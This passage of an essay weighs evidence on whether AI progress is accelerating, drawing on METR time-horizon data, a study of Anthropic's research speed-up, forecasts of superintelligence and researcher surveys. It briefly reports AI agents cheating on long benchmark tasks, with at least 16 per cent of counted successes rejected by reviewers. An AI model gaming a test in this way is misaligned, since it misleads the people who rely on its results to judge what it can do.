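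The latest estimate of the doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than either prediction. It comes from harder tasks and probably covers more than one year, so it doesn't show that progress has slowed, but it also doesn't show doubling times shrinking on schedule.

### Anthropic's models since October 2025

The best evidence for a second acceleration comes from a single company. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, with access to results from unreleased models. The team measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

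Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The METR team was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

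Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. The remaining evidence is a graph with few points, which people interpret differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says that the public models alone could look like a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos Preview, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue along the steeper line. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

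Cotra drew the most dramatic conclusion, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She reasons that progress comes from more computing power as well as better software, so if software has doubled overall progress, it must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter about equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must be doing four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easier ideas are found first, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If the acceleration keeps compounding, her "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year.

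Her estimate is very sensitive to the starting figure because she squares it. A doubling of software progress implies four times as much labour, but a 1.4-fold gain implies only twice as much. Still, her argument explains why a modest change on a graph could reflect a large change inside a laboratory.

The two accelerations look a little like Schmidhuber's pattern. The pace of improvement nearly doubled each time, from about eight points a year before April 2024 to 15 until October 2025, and then to 29 on Anthropic's version of the index. But this sequence joins the whole industry's record to one company's, and its two changes of pace give only one interval, of 18 months, which can't show that intervals are shrinking. If the pace doubled again well before April 2027, that would be the first real sign of convergence in these data. If it kept doubling every 18 months, growth would be much faster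 than exponential but still wouldn't converge on a date.

### Clean tasks and full benchmarks

Both measures depend on tasks that a computer can mark. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, which usually involves other people, unstated requirements and knowledge of earlier decisions. The people who set the human times were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less. In earlier studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when it was tested automatically.

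Companies also train their models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, especially in programming and mathematics. This may have sped up progress on the same kinds of task that benchmarks contain. The time horizon and the capabilities index both use such tasks, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems, as is the agreement between Modis and Panov.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

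The human times are uncertain for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. It later warned that any horizon above 16 hours measured with those tasks was unreliable. Cheating is a further problem on tasks longer than eight hours, where reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that had counted as successes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

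Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, instead of assuming its form. Difficulty for AI barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the speed-up around 2024 may be an artifact of measuring progress in human time. Above 30 minutes, the relationship is close to the one METR assumes, which makes the growth since early 2025 harder to attribute to the measure.

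The trend has survived other checks fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people who had tried a task and failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less secure, and counting the failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. Multiplying every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with the length of the task would. Such an error could arise if METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people, which the analysis couldn't test.

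Ability also varies a great deal between fields, though METR found similar exponential trends in several of them. In its 2025 comparison, horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing about as fast. This partly answers critics who say that software is a special case, because other work may be a few years behind software and improving at a similar speed.

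### Benchmark scores and work inside the companies

A more direct test is to compare the benchmarks with what AI does for the companies that build it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the technology writer and investor Ramez Naam did this with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research. He used the capabilities index to extend METR's trend and estimated that the best AI of September 2026 had an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours, meaning that it could complete tasks that take a person that long four times in five. That was 133 times the horizon on real research tasks at OpenAI, which was about 12 minutes, and 177 times the horizon at Google, which was about nine.

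Part of the gap arises because the best AI on the extended trend was ahead of the models the two companies had measured. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41, which are still very large. He also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks would suggest. This second finding matters more for the question of convergence, although four months is a short time.

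Naam lists three objections to his comparison. The capabilities index may be a poor way to extend METR's trend, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he used, and some real tasks may be impossible. The third could matter more than it sounds. If 15 per cent of tasks were impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea was wrong, the AI would have to succeed at 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. With b = 1 in METR's curve, that would cut the 80 per cent horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If 19 per cent were impossible, the horizon would be cut to a twentieth, and above 20 per cent there would be no 80 per cent horizon. A 50 per cent horizon would be far less sensitive to impossible tasks.

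None of this fully closes the gap, and the evidence on the other side is also flawed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. The economic signs were also mixed in the spring of 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, found that AI companies' revenue seemed to be accelerating, but mainly because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to speed up progress by much. METR's study of Anthropic, half a year later, points to a larger effect.

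### The challenges of 2012

Schmidhuber's critics in 2012 wanted to see particular abilities, which a curve of measured progress can't demonstrate. Sloman asked about mathematical, scientific and practical performances, and Bringsjord and his co-authors asked about unscripted debate.

In mathematics, AI has gone far beyond what had seemed likely. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which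 a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Sloman might not accept even this proof as an answer to his question. He has long been interested in how toddlers and the first geometers came to see what is possible in space, before anyone had written down axioms. Even a deep formal proof is closer to the symbol manipulation that computers were always expected to do well. But the proof does show that machines can contribute to important new mathematics.

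The evidence from science is more mixed. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which used to take months or years to determine in a laboratory, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But people chose the problem and supplied the decades of measurements that AlphaFold learned from. Choosing a problem is a different skill from solving one, and METR's failed attempt to get useful evaluations from AI models suggests that they are still weak at it.

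Practical skill with objects has improved more slowly. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported that robots running its π0.5 model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never seen. This was progress on the right problem, since Sloman's squirrels and nest-building birds also cope with unfamiliar places, but tidying a room requires much less planning than building a crane from Meccano. METR compared fields the same year and found that self-driving cars were improving at only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months, which is several times as long as in software. Robots have surely improved since then, but these results suggest that physical skills don't automatically improve as fast as skills at computer tasks.

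GPT-4 has met the challenge from Bringsjord and his co-authors, at least in writing. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4 in short online exchanges. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64 per cent of the cases where there was a difference. GPT-4 was two years old when the paper was published. The critics would probably reply that persuading someone isn't the same as reasoning well, and the study didn't measure the quality of the arguments.

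These achievements show how far AI has come, but they provide little evidence about whether progress is accelerating. Nobody recorded how close machines were to each one in 2014 or 2018, so there is no series of measurements to fit a trend to.

### What AI researchers expect

The largest survey of researchers is now badly out of date. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people in late 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. About 15 per cent of those invited took part. They were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued without serious disruption. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey a year earlier.

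The answers depended heavily on the wording. Another question asked when machines would be able to replace people in every occupation, and its 50 per cent date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for the first question. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the second event should come no later than the first. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of either.

The survey's roughly even odds for the intelligence-explosion argument were conditional on AI doing nearly all research, so they weren't a forecast of an explosion by any date. The tenfold speed-up in the question is also compatible with steady exponential growth afterwards.

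An older survey asked more directly how long AI would take to go from human level to far beyond it. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom reported the views of 170 people surveyed in 2012 and 2013, some of them at conferences on general AI. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2040. Schmidhuber gives the same date for his Omega point, which the survey question didn't mention. The median chance of superintelligence was 10 per cent within two years of machines reaching human level, and 75 per cent within 30 years. Most respondents expected AI to far surpass people eventually, but few expected the sudden explosion that Good had described.

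Researchers who agree that AI will advance may still disagree about how. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. This is compatible with a date of 2047, since new methods could arrive by then.

All three surveys predate the agents of 2026, and researchers have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, a task today's coding agents can easily do. Their forecasts are more useful as a record of how quickly expectations have changed than as evidence about when, or whether, progress will converge.
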